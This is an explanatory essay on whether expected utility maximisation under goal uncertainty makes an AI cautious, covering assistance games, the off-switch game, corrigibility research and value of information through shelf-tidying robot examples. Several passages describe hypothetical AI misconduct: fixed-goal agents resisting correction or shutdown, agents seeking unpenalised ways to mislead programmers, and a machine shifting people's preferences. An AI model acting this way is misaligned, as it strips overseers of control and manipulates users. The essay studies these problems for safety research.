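# Can expected utility maximisation explain why an AI would act cautiously and ask questions?

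## The claim, the rival view and the terms both use

Expected utility maximisation is the standard theory, in economics and artificial intelligence, of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its actions will lead to. AI safety researchers disagree about how much caution the theory can explain. Suppose a household robot is about to clear a shelf but does not know whether the shelf holds clutter the owner wants gone or things she means to keep. A sensible human helper would hesitate or ask. The dispute is over whether a robot that maximises expected utility would do the same without further instruction, or whether its designers would have to add a rule.

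### Utility, probability and an uncertain goal

A utility is a number that expresses how good an outcome is, and a utility function gives such a number to every outcome. Most actions can turn out in several ways. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of those outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, write it in the form that goes back to the statistician L. J. Savage:

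ν(x) = Σ p(s) · u(x(s))

The expected utility of an act x is the sum, over all possible states of the world s, of the probability p(s) times the utility u of what x brings about in s. A maximiser picks the act with the highest expected utility.

In this formula the agent may be unsure about the world, but it is sure about u. In this debate, the agent is also unsure about u. It assigns a probability to each of several candidate utility functions, called goal hypotheses, and wants to maximise whichever one is true. Such an agent has an uncertain goal. It calculates expected utility by averaging over the goal hypotheses as well as over possible states of the world.

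Suppose the robot has two goal hypotheses. If the things on the shelf are clutter, clearing it is worth 10. If the owner means to keep them, clearing it is worth −30, since she will have to dig them out of the bin. Leaving the shelf alone is worth 0 either way. If the robot assigns a probability of 80% to clutter, clearing has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2, so it clears the shelf.

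Now suppose the owner walks past and straightens one of the objects. Say she would do this with probability 0.2 if the things were clutter and 0.6 if she meant to keep them. Bayesian updating takes in this evidence by multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. The products are 0.16 and 0.12, so the probability of clutter falls to about 57% and the probability that she meant to keep the things rises to about 43%. The expected utility of clearing the shelf drops to about −7, so the robot leaves it alone, although clutter is still the more likely hypothesis. The size of the possible loss and one piece of evidence are enough to produce this caution, without a rule about being careful with other people's things.

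The sum in the example makes sense only if the 10 and the −30 are on a common scale. Doubling every number under one hypothesis doesn't change the ranking of actions under that hypothesis, but it does change the average. The choice of scale therefore partly determines how cautious the agent will be.

### Russell's three principles and the assistance game

The claim is that the example generalises, and that an agent's caution and questions follow from maximising expected utility while it is uncertain about its goal. Such an agent will sometimes ask, wait or let a person overrule it because doing so has the highest expected utility of its options.

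Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the claim its best-known form in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The book sets out three principles, which Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, quotes in his summary. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. None of these principles includes an instruction to ask, wait or obey. Russell expects these behaviours to follow from the principles, and Shah's summary describes the uncertainty as "a feature, not a bug" for that reason.

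*You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, an explainer on the book, notes that a "preference" in the principles is an ordering of outcomes. Someone who likes apples better than bananas, and bananas better than clementines, also likes apples better than clementines, and the same idea extends to whole lives. The explainer also presents the principles as a guide for designers and warns against treating them as laws to code into a machine. The wording of the third principle has grown stronger. In conference slides that the Future of Life Institute (2017) published, Russell called human behaviour the "best" source of information about human values. The book calls it the "ultimate" source, which makes everything else the machine learns about preferences depend on how it interprets behaviour.

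The mathematical setting for the principles is the assistance game, a model in which a person and a machine share one utility function that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the original version, with Russell among the authors. Play goes as follows:

1. Chance draws a starting state and a parameter θ, which fixes what the person values. Both players know the probabilities behind the draw, but only the person sees θ.
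2. At each step the person and the robot both choose an action, and each sees what the other did.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.
4. The world moves to a new state, and the process repeats.

The robot's reward comes from the person getting what she wants, but the robot does not adopt her desires as its own. If she wants coffee in the morning, the robot is rewarded when she has coffee, not when it has coffee itself.

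In a small example from the paper, a person can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, with θ somewhere between 0 and 1. Suppose θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that began with all values of θ equally likely, and assumed she had simply made the items worth most to her, would conclude only that θ is above 0.5. It would estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. She does better to make one of each. That pair is worth 0.04 less than two paperclips, but a robot that infers from it that she is nearly indifferent will make 50 of each, worth 50.

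She has taught the robot something, though the rules don't mention teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the general point that the shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, "without explicitly encoding these as objectives of the actors". This is the most compact statement of the claim about caution and questions. The claim depends on treating the person as a player. In an earlier model by Fern and colleagues (2014), a machine also helped a person whose goal it could not see, but the model treated her as part of the environment, so it could not represent her reasons for teaching.

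The model is still in use. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses much the same definition, except that the robot sees the person's move before making its own. Practical use has lagged. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) recommend assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI assistants on people's judgements of their answers. But they note that researchers had so far explored the games only in simple settings. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell called assistance games first of all an analytical tool. He doubted that building one into a present-day system would by itself do much to reduce the gravest risks, because the available methods for tracking uncertainty about objectives were too weak.

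### The rival view

The opposing view starts with a maximiser whose goal is fixed. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argued in *Corrigibility* that an agent maximising a utility function U has, by default, a reason to stop its programmers from replacing U, since a future in which it pursues a different function scores badly by U. This holds even if the agent knows that the programmers had always meant to give it the other function. They used the word corrigibility for the disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown. They considered making the agent uncertain about its utility function as a way to produce this disposition, but rejected the idea because such an agent would still resist correction of the procedure it uses to work out its goal.

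Suppose, for example, that a robot is tidying a shelf and its designers have wrongly told it that anything untouched for a month is clutter. The robot may be very unsure which objects the owner has touched, but it has no doubts about the instruction, which is what needs correcting.

This leads easily to the view that designers must add deference as a separate constraint, meaning a rule, penalty or priority that holds whatever the agent believes about its goal. Soares and colleagues argued that not every such constraint would be enough, because an agent penalised for deception still has a reason to look for ways of misleading its programmers that the penalty's definition of deception does not cover. They wanted an agent with no such reason, but reported that they did not have one. A decade later, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) found little progress on goals that are both useful and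 corrigible.

Both camps hold that a machine with a fixed objective will resist being switched off; as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." They disagree about whether making the machine uncertain about its objective removes that resistance, and for how long.

A researcher can also rely on the robot's uncertainty for one purpose and on a priority imposed by the designer for another. Benavoli and colleagues prove, within an assistance game, that a robot dealing with a fully rational person always stays under her supervision. With a person of limited rationality, they find, it does so only if it explicitly models its own uncertainty about her utility. For shutdown, however, they give the shutdown instruction strict priority over the task, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for evading the instruction.

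### What counts as goal-directed

Both sides speak of goal-directed agents. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defines a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Shah's essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* offers a test using two programs that play perfect noughts and crosses. One works out its moves from the rules, and the other looks them up in a giant table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The first program still plays well, but the second follows its table and loses. An observer who knows the first program's goal can therefore predict what it will do in a new situation. In the same way, an observer can predict that a coffee-fetching robot will avoid an off switch even if it has never met one, provided that fetching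 coffee really is its goal.

In a comment under Shah (2019), *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, he sorted AI systems into three kinds:

- an agent that maximises a known, definite utility function;
- an agent that maximises a utility function it is unsure of, and learns about from people;
- a system that does not maximise any simple utility function.

He wrote that an agent with a known function is clearly goal-directed and that a system with no simple function is not. He found it hard to classify an agent that learns its function from people, as the agent in an assistance game does. Such an agent acts on somebody else's goal. If the owner of the shelf takes up collecting and wants every object kept, a robot that serves her will start protecting things it would have thrown away the week before, so it is odd to describe the robot as directed at tidiness.

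Steven Byrnes, another commenter, argued the other side. He saw no fundamental difference between wanting to help a person achieve her goals and wanting a racing car to go as fast as possible. Helping the person requires observing her and learning how she responds to things, just as making the car faster requires observing it and learning how it responds to different fuels. He thought the practical difference was that helping the person does not seem to bring dangerous intermediate aims, and Shah broadly agreed. In a later comment under the essay on intuitions, a writer who appears to be Shah gave up the label "not goal-directed" for agents that pursue other people's goals, but kept the distinction.

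The broader usage of "goal-directed" is more convenient. Under it, an agent is goal-directed if it chooses actions for their expected contribution to some goal, even if it does not know exactly what the goal is. The robot in an assistance game is therefore goal-directed, though no definition could settle whether it will accept correction. Shah himself hoped for systems that do not maximise a simple function at all, but he did not claim to know how to build them.

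### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that caution follows from expected utility maximisation do not all mean the same thing.

The weakest version of the claim is that a maximiser can behave this way. One example proves it, and the robot that left the shelf alone is such an example. This refutes the view that a goal-directed machine must act without caution, but a designer cannot infer from it how often such cases will arise.

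A stronger version of the claim is that expected utility maximisation produces this behaviour under stated conditions. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same four researchers as the original assistance game, shows that a robot has a positive incentive to let a person switch it off if she is somewhat rational and the robot is uncertain what she wants. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) likewise holds only that keeping the off switch "can become" rational for a robot that treats the person's decision as evidence. The mathematics behind such claims is seldom in doubt, so the main thing to check is whether the conditions hold in a real system and continue to hold as it learns.

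*How to make AI that works, for us*, an article in BBC Science Focus, makes the boldest version of the claim. It describes a formal problem of this kind and says that machines which solve it "are guaranteed to be beneficial to us". Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports Russell's view that uncertainty about our preferences, together with the need to look to us for guidance, will keep AI systems safe. The guarantee in the BBC article also has conditions. The person must act roughly in line with her preferences, the machine's objective must be to satisfy them, and the machine must solve the problem.

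Shah, who is sympathetic to Russell's approach, thought one further condition was likely to fail. A machine that learns from behaviour needs some mapping from what people do to what they want. If the mapping is inaccurate, the machine will learn a different goal, and Shah allowed that the result could be catastrophic. This objection rules out an unconditional guarantee but does not affect the possibility claim. Whether the conditional claim holds then depends on how wrong the mapping can be before the machine stops deferring. The rival camp considers this case the most important, because people most need to correct a machine when its designers have made this kind of mistake.

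## Why uncertainty about the goal changes nothing by itself

The robot in the shelf example was unsure of its goal but ready to clear the shelf anyway. It became cautious only after it saw the owner straighten an object. If it could never observe anything that bears on whether the objects are clutter, it would behave exactly like a robot that is certain of its goal and whose utility function is the average of the candidate utility functions, weighted by probability.

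### The averaging result

The proof takes two lines. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the goal hypotheses, and p₁, p₂ and so on their probabilities. Let π be a policy, meaning a complete plan for what to do in every situation, and let P(h | π) be the probability that following π leads to the course of events h. The expected utility of the policy is

EU(π) = Σᵢ pᵢ · [ Σₕ P(h | π) · uᵢ(h) ]

Adding up in the other order gives the same total:

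EU(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) · ū(h), where ū(h) = Σᵢ pᵢ · uᵢ(h)

The second line is the expected utility of π for an agent that is certain its utility function is ū. By the linearity of expectation, this agent and the uncertain one give every policy the same score, so they choose the same policy.

The assumption about observations makes P(h | π) independent of i. If the owner frowns more often when the things on the shelf are keepsakes, the probability of a course of events that includes a frown depends on which hypothesis is true. Seeing a frown then changes the agent's weights on the hypotheses, so an average with fixed weights no longer reproduces its choices.

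With new figures for the shelf, the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to the things on it being clutter. Clearing the shelf is worth +10 if they are clutter and −50 if the owner means to keep them, and leaving it is worth 0. The average for clearing is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = +4, so the robot clears the shelf, just as it would if it were certain that clearing was worth +4. If clearing things the owner means to keep is worth −100 instead, the average is −1 and the robot leaves the shelf alone. An agent with a fixed goal weighs stakes in the same way when it turns down a bet at bad odds, so the robot's apparent caution is not specific to doubt about its goal, though a designer might credit it to that doubt.

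Hedging doesn't require anything more either. Suppose the robot could also put the things in a box in the cupboard, which is worth +6 if they are clutter and −1 if they are not. With a possible loss of −100 from clearing, boxing has the highest average, 5.3, although it is not the best option under either hypothesis. A robot certain that its reward was the average would also choose boxing. The same property of averages affects *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a probability distribution over reward functions from an expert's behaviour. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Choi and Kim showed that the best policy for the average reward function can be inconsistent with the behaviour from which the machine inferred that function.

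In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir proved the averaging result for agents that act over many steps and collect a reward in each state they visit. The value of a fixed policy is the sum of the states' rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy visits that state, with later visits counting for less. Those visit counts depend on the policy and on how the world works but not on the rewards, so averaging over reward functions only replaces each reward by its mean. They used the result as a shortcut, since a programmer can find the policy with the smallest expected loss by solving one ordinary problem with the mean reward.

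Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended the theorem to a version of the assistance game in which the person first gives a demonstration and the robot then acts alone. In their paperclip example, suppose the person makes one paperclip and one staple whenever θ, the value of a paperclip to her, is between 1/3 and 2/3. A robot that started with all values of θ equally likely and then sees this demonstration will act as though θ were 1/2. It will make 50 of each, which is worth 50 to her. If θ is 0.35, 90 staples would have been worth 58.5. The robot's beliefs allow for this, but it can't learn anything more before it acts, so its remaining uncertainty doesn't affect what it makes.

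*The Off-Switch Game*, by the same researchers, describes the averaging result as well known. It also says the result stops applying when a person may reveal something about the reward by pressing an off switch.

### Expected information gain

In *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, Michael Cohen (2023) proposed that expected information gain, rather than uncertainty about the utility function, makes an agent conservative. Expected information gain measures how far the agent expects its later beliefs to diverge from its present ones. Cohen used the averaging result to correct the common intuition that an agent unsure of its utility function will act conservatively until it knows more. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is highest when all the hypotheses are equally probable, but an agent with very high entropy can still act without hesitation if it expects no future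 observation to change its beliefs.

A robot's uncertainty does not determine its expected information gain. A robot that assigns 50% probability to the clutter hypothesis and will never meet the owner is as uncertain as it can be between two hypotheses, but its expected information gain is zero. A robot that is 99% sure and about to speak to her still has something to learn.

Yudkowsky's *Moral uncertainty* gives an extreme case of the first situation. The agent's true utility function depends on a quantum coin that someone flipped inside a sealed box and then destroyed with explosives. If the agent thinks it can never find out how the coin landed, it will behave as if it had one fixed utility function.

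Rohin Shah replied to Cohen in the comments that he speaks of utility uncertainty because that is what a programmer changes in the code, replacing a known reward function with a distribution over reward functions. He agreed with Cohen's main point, that the change makes a difference only while there is still information to gain about the utility function.

Cohen wrote that the information an agent expects to gain from its own chosen course of action goes to zero "pretty fast". Shah objected that the theorem Cohen cited concerns only the limit and doesn't show how quickly the gain approaches it. Cohen replied that he believed the total gain over all time steps was finite, which would make the gain per step shrink faster than 1/t. A finite total does not quite guarantee that rate, since it allows occasional late bursts of learning, but it does guarantee that the total amount left to learn approaches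 zero over time.

Expected information gain is a better guide than uncertainty, but an agent can expect to learn about its goal and still have no reason to hold back. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, eating cake is worth 8 to an agent if Lee Harvey Oswald shot President Kennedy and 10 if he did not. Yudkowsky writes that this agent will be motivated to study political history. But if the only alternative is bread worth 5, the agent should eat the cake whoever shot Kennedy. The research is useful only if another option, such as a pie worth 9, would be the better choice in one of the two cases. Similarly, a question has value to a maximiser only if some answer would change what it does.

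### Adaptive utility

In the 1970s, decades before the assistance game, the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot began publishing on agents that are unsure of their own preferences. They observed in *Adaptive Utility* (1987) that standard decision theory lets new information change an agent's probabilities but not its utilities. They proposed that people also learn what they like by comparing the utility they expected from something with the utility they got.

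Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, gave the theory a more formal footing. Cyert and DeGroot had made utility depend on an unknown parameter. Houlding interpreted this parameter as the decision maker's "state of mind", meaning her true preferences, which she may not know. Her adaptive utility for an option is its average utility over the possible states of mind. His example is a woman buying fruit for lunch who has often eaten apples but has never tasted a banana. The averaging result holds here too, although this literature is not about machines. Houlding noted that if she buys fruit only once, adaptive utility gives the same advice as the classical theory with her expected preferences filled in. The same is true over a series of purchases if she can't learn about her preferences along the way.

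When she can learn, adaptive utility often favours boldness. A banana at the first lunch may be worth buying even if she expects to like it slightly less than an apple, because she will know which fruit to buy afterwards. Cyert and DeGroot, in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (1987), described such exploration as an investment whose return is information. Houlding also reports a study by Erdem and Keane of three years of detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model in which shoppers considered what they would learn from a new brand fit the purchases slightly better than one in which they always bought what currently seemed best.

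The same reasoning can make the robot less careful with the owner's things. In the earlier case, it left a shelf alone because clearing it might lose 100. Suppose there are now two such shelves, the owner wants either both cleared or both left, and the robot can find out which only by clearing one and seeing how she reacts. If it clears the first, there is a 90% chance that it gains 10 and can then gain another 10 from the second, and a 10% chance that it loses 100 and leaves the second alone. The expected utility is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−100) = 8, so the chance to learn what she wants leads it to clear a shelf it would otherwise have left alone. Cohen's proposal therefore also needs the agent to be able to get the information without first doing the thing that might be harmful.

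### Risk aversion

An agent can also be cautious without any doubt about its goal. Economists call an agent risk-averse if its utility function is concave, meaning that each additional unit of what it values adds less utility than the one before. Suppose a robot is moving the owner's books and is certain that its utility is the square root of the number that survive. A method that saves exactly 50 books has a utility of about 7.1. A method with an even chance of saving 100 or none has an expected utility of 5. The robot picks the safe method, although both save 50 books on average.

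Telling each robot its true utility function would distinguish this caution from caution about the goal. The robot with the books already knows its function, so it would stay just as careful. The robot at the shelf would learn that the things are clutter and clear them away.

An agent may also be unsure how risk-averse it should be. One of Houlding's examples has three candidate utility functions for rewards between 0 and 100, all concave but to different degrees. An even chance of 0 or 100 is worth as much as a sure 23 under the most risk-averse function and a sure 32 under the least. If all three are equally probable and the agent can't learn more, it treats the gamble as worth about 28, as would an agent that was certain of a single, intermediate level of risk aversion.

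A designer can make uncertainty about the goal produce caution directly, but only by no longer maximising average utility over all cases. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mentions work that uses a distribution over reward functions to maximise conditional value-at-risk, the average over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. A robot that considered only the worst 10% of cases would score clearing the shelf at −50 and leave it alone, whereas an expected utility maximiser would clear it. The caution comes from the new criterion, which is a milder version of planning for the worst hypothesis.

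### The scale problem

All these averages require a common scale across the hypotheses. The first shelf example had one, but expected utility theory does not supply it. A person's preferences determine her utility function only up to a choice of zero and unit, much as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Moving the zero under one hypothesis shifts every option's average equally, so it never affects the decision, but changing the unit can.

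In the shelf example, raising the possible loss from 50 to 100 changed the robot's decision from clearing the shelf to leaving it alone. Under the hypothesis that the owner wants to keep her things, and with only two options, both numbers represent the same preference, that the robot leave them. The larger number might represent a greater loss to her or only a change of unit, but the robot's decision changes either way.

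Boutilier (2003) pointed out this sensitivity in decisions that average over possible utility functions. According to Houlding, Boutilier addressed it by assuming that all the candidate functions share the same best and worst outcomes, and by giving each of those outcomes the same value in every function. Houlding thought this too restrictive because it rules out cases where one hypothesis reverses the preferences of another, as happens with apples and bananas and with the shelf.

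In Houlding's own method, the decision maker compares outcomes across states of mind. In a medical example, a patient doesn't know whether fast recovery matters more to her than anything else or is only fairly important. She might judge that her utilities run from 0 to 1 in the first case but only from 0.2 to 0.7 in the second, where less is at stake. To get these figures, she has to consider gambles over what her preferences will be, which Houlding conceded nobody can actually play.

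Philosophers face the same problem when they average over moral theories. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes a theory on which a population's value is its average utility multiplied by two to the power of the number of people. With ten thousand people, the multiplier has more than three thousand digits, so the theory dominates the average even if the decision maker thinks it almost certainly false. A robot would have the same problem if one far-fetched hypothesis about its goal assigned very large utilities, and it could become paralysed or reckless depending on what that hypothesis favoured.

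The usual response is to normalise, rescaling the utility functions so that they match in some respect. The simplest rule sets the best option to 1 and the worst to 0 under each hypothesis. In the shelf example, clearing then averages 0.9 and leaving averages 0.1. The robot therefore clears the shelf, however large the original loss. With two options, this rule makes it follow the more probable hypothesis and ignore the stakes.

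Comparing a wider range of outcomes makes the size of the possible loss matter again. If a house fire counts as −1,000 under both hypotheses and the rule sets that to 0, the robot clears the shelf when the possible loss is 50 and leaves it when the loss is 100, as before. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* also recommends normalising across all the decisions an agent might face, but its reason is that normalising within each decision separately can lead an agent to choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

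Researchers have not agreed on which property to equalise. The same paper tentatively favours variance, which measures how widely the options' values spread around their mean. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which reports joint work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, found no method clearly superior. It raises the worry that equalising variance can make the result depend on details that every theory considers irrelevant, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal. The rule based on the best and worst options avoids this problem.

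A common scale may be easier to find for a household robot, since its hypotheses all concern one person. If a minute of the owner's time matters equally to her whether or not she wants the things on the shelf, the designer can use that minute as the unit. A loss of 50 could then mean fifty minutes spent searching the bin. Commenters on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* discussed a similar idea, giving one dollar the same value under every theory, and noted that it could go badly wrong with theories that give money almost no weight.

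## Why an expected utility maximiser asks questions

Uncertainty about the goal matters once the robot can learn something before it acts, and the simplest way to learn is to ask. In the shelf example, there is a 90% chance that the things on the shelf are clutter. Clearing them is worth +10 if they are and −50 if the owner wants to keep them. If the robot doesn't ask, it clears the shelf, for an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. If it asks and the owner answers truthfully, it clears the shelf when she says the things are clutter, gaining 10, and leaves them alone when she wants them, gaining nothing. The expected utility of asking is therefore 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

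The difference of 5 is the value of information, which is how much expected utility rises if the agent learns something before it chooses. Here it is 5 because the answer removes a 10% chance of losing 50. The robot should therefore give up at most 5 units of utility to get the answer. If one unit is a minute of the owner's time, the robot will ask her whenever the question takes her less than five minutes.

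### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an expected utility maximiser never expects to do worse by taking in free information before it chooses. Information is free if getting it changes neither the agent's options nor the utilities of their outcomes. The theorem applies to an agent that is certain that, after learning something, it will update its probabilities by conditionalisation (the Bayesian updating of the first shelf example) and then maximise expected utility again.

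*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Good was answering a puzzle the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. Someone betting on a horse can work out its chance of winning from the jockey's name alone, or from everything she knows about the race. On the theory of probability that Ayer was attacking, both figures are correct relative to their own evidence, so it is unclear why she should prefer the second. Good answered that she can expect to choose better if she uses the figure based on everything she knows.

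The proof is short. Let pᵢ be the probability of goal hypothesis i, uᵢ(a) the utility of action a under that hypothesis, and P(e | i) the probability of hearing answer e if the hypothesis is true. Define

S(a, e) = Σᵢ pᵢ · P(e | i) · uᵢ(a)

This is the part of the action's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the answer is e. Adding it up over all possible answers gives the action's ordinary expected utility. An agent that chooses now therefore gets

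maxₐ Σₑ S(a, e)

An agent that asks first can choose a different action after each answer. Conditionalising on e divides every pᵢ · P(e | i) by the overall probability of e. This divides every action's score by the same number, so the best action after hearing e is the one with the highest S(a, e). Weighting the result by the probability of e cancels the division, and the agent expects to get

Σₑ maxₐ S(a, e)

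Let a* be the action that is best without asking. After each answer, the best action scores at least as well as a*, because a* is still available. The total over all the answers is therefore at least as large with asking as without. The two totals are equal only if one action is best after every answer that has some chance of coming up. Bradley and Steele (2016) summarise this in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* by saying that the average of the maximums is at least as high as the maximum average.

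Good's hypotheses were about the state of the world. His proof also holds for hypotheses about the agent's goal, provided that the utilities under each hypothesis share a common scale. Houlding extended the concept of the value of information to decision makers who are unsure of their own preferences.

Others found the result before Good. Frank Ramsey proved a version in the 1920s, in a note first published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. The logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and L. J. Savage included a proof in his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) also lists similar results by David Blackwell (1951) and Ronald Howard (1966). Blackwell compared sources of information and showed that if one source is a garbled version of another, no expected utility maximiser does better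 with the garbled one.

### Answers that may be wrong

The owner's answers could be garbled in this sense. She might mishear the question or forget what she put on the shelf. Suppose she is right 90% of the time, whichever hypothesis is true. Four cases are then possible:

- The things are clutter and she says so (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%).
- They are clutter and she says she wants them (0.9 × 0.1 = 9%).
- She means to keep them and says so (0.1 × 0.9 = 9%).
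- She means to keep them but calls them clutter (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%).

If she calls them clutter, clearing the shelf contributes 0.81 × 10 + 0.01 × (−50) = 7.6. If she says she wants them, clearing contributes 0.09 × 10 + 0.09 × (−50) = −3.6, so the robot does better by leaving them. The table shows S(a, e) for the two actions.

| | She answers "clutter" | She answers "keep" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
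| Clear the shelf | 7.6 | −3.6 | 4 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best action after each answer | 7.6 | 0 | 7.6 |

Without asking, the robot must pick one row, and the better row totals 4. If it asks, it can take the better entry in each column, for a total of 7.6. The gain from asking is 3.6, compared with 5 when the answers are truthful.

Asking gains the robot 3.6 on average, but sometimes leaves it worse off. In 9% of cases, the owner wrongly says that she wants the things, and the robot misses a gain of 10 that it would have had by not asking. In another 9%, her answer saves it from losing 50. The theorem guarantees only that the second kind of case outweighs the first on average.

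The gain from asking shrinks as the answers become less reliable, and it reaches zero while they are still evidence of what the owner wants. The robot clears the shelf whenever the probability of clutter is above five in six, or about 83%. If the owner is right only 60% of the time and says she wants the things, that probability drops from 90% to about 86%. The robot has learned something about its goal, but the answer is worth nothing to it because it clears the shelf anyway. Her answer has value to this robot only if she is right more than about 64% of the time.

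In Ramsey's version of the theorem, all relevant evidence has some value, because the agent chooses the values of continuous variables, as a robot would in setting a thermostat, and any relevant evidence moves the best setting a little. Skyrms explains this geometrically in *The Value of Knowledge*. If the expected utility of the best available action is plotted against the probability of a hypothesis, the curve bends upwards. The possible answers to a question would move the probability up or down, but their average effect on it is zero. Because the curve bends upwards, the agent's expected utility averaged over those answers is higher than its expected utility without asking. With finitely many actions, the curve is made of straight segments, and a question adds nothing if every possible answer leaves the probability on the same segment. A robot that can only clear a shelf or leave it will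 therefore ask less often than one that can adjust what it does by degrees.

### Choosing which question to ask

In practice, the robot could ask several people many questions. For each question, it can calculate the expected gain as in the table and subtract the utility lost by asking. It then asks the question with the highest net value, updates on the answer and repeats the calculation. It acts when no remaining question has a positive net value.

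Suppose the owner answers truthfully but is busy, so asking her reduces utility by 3. Her housemate is right 90% of the time, and asking him reduces utility by 1. The net value of asking is 5 − 3 = 2 for the owner and 3.6 − 1 = 2.6 for the housemate, so the robot asks the housemate first. If he says "clutter", the probability that the owner wants the things falls to about 1.2%. A truthful answer from her would then be worth only about 0.6 on average, which is less than the 3 lost by asking her, so the robot clears the shelf. If he says "keep", the two hypotheses become equally likely, and without more information the robot would leave the shelf alone. A truthful answer from the owner is then worth 5 again, because there is an even chance that it would let the robot clear the shelf and gain 10, so the robot asks her too.

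Researchers on preference elicitation, which studies how a computer should find out what a user wants, developed this kind of procedure long before the assistance game. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, start from a probability distribution over the user's utility function, which a program might learn from similar people. Their method uses the value of information to judge how relevant each question is to the decision. It stops asking when the expected loss from recommending the option that currently looks best falls below a preset threshold.

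In the shelf example, this expected loss is 5 before the robot asks anyone. It falls to about 0.6 after the housemate says "clutter", so with a threshold of 1 the robot would stop asking. No further answers about her preferences could be worth more than the expected loss, so a program that stops when that loss falls below the smallest disutility of asking any question never stops too early. It may go on too long if the remaining questions are uninformative.

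Boutilier, in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, likewise observes that a program can usually make the best decision without knowing everything about the user's preferences. If some outcomes cannot occur in the current situation, their utilities do not affect the decision. The program can also ignore relevant information if the burden of obtaining it outweighs the benefit. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of planning by an agent that cannot see the full state of its surroundings. In preference elicitation, the hidden part is the user's utility function, and at each step the agent either asks another question or makes its decision.

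Planning the whole exchange in this way corrects an error in the simple procedure, which values each question as if it were the last. Suppose the only people at home are two guests, each right 60% of the time, whose mistakes are independent. As before, neither answer alone would change what the robot does, so a robot that looks one question ahead values each question at zero and asks neither guest. But if both guests say "keep", the robot should leave the shelf alone, because clearing it in that case would contribute 0.9 × 0.16 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.36 × (−50) = −0.36 to expected utility. The pair of questions is therefore worth 0.36, and a robot that looks two questions ahead will ask the first guest if each question lowers utility by 0.1.

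Looking ahead makes an agent ask more, but the computation grows quickly. With ten yes-or-no questions to choose from, there are 5,760 possible sequences of three questions and answers, and the agent has to work out its best action at the end of each.

An agent can also learn from experience which questions are worth asking. *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information* (Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé, 2021) describes an agent trained to find objects in simulated houses, such as a mug in a kitchen. At each step it could move, or it could ask an assistant to describe its current location, describe the goal or set an easier intermediate goal. Each request carried a fixed penalty, and ending the search carried a penalty that depended on how far the agent still was from completing the task. The agent learned by trial and error which requests improved its results enough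 to outweigh the penalty for asking. In houses it had not seen before, it succeeded up to seven times as often as an agent working alone.

Nguyen and colleagues did not want the agent to imitate people's questions, because people recognise objects easily and seldom ask what is next to them, while a robot with poor vision may need to know that. The assistant in the experiment was a program that always knew the agent's position and goal, and the best route. The result therefore shows that an agent can learn when reliable help is worth asking for, but not how it would cope with a person who is sometimes wrong.

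### Agents that refuse free information

Good's theorem is false without its conditions. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz even puts "proved" in quotation marks.

One condition is that gathering the information must change nothing except the agent's beliefs. Skyrms gives an example from a film where this fails. Costello has to keep a match dry, and when Abbott asks whether he is sure that it is dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check. Asking a person a question can also violate the condition. If the robot asks the owner whether she really needs all those things, the question may change what she wants. Neth raises this possibility and notes that a machine might have an incentive to shift people's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

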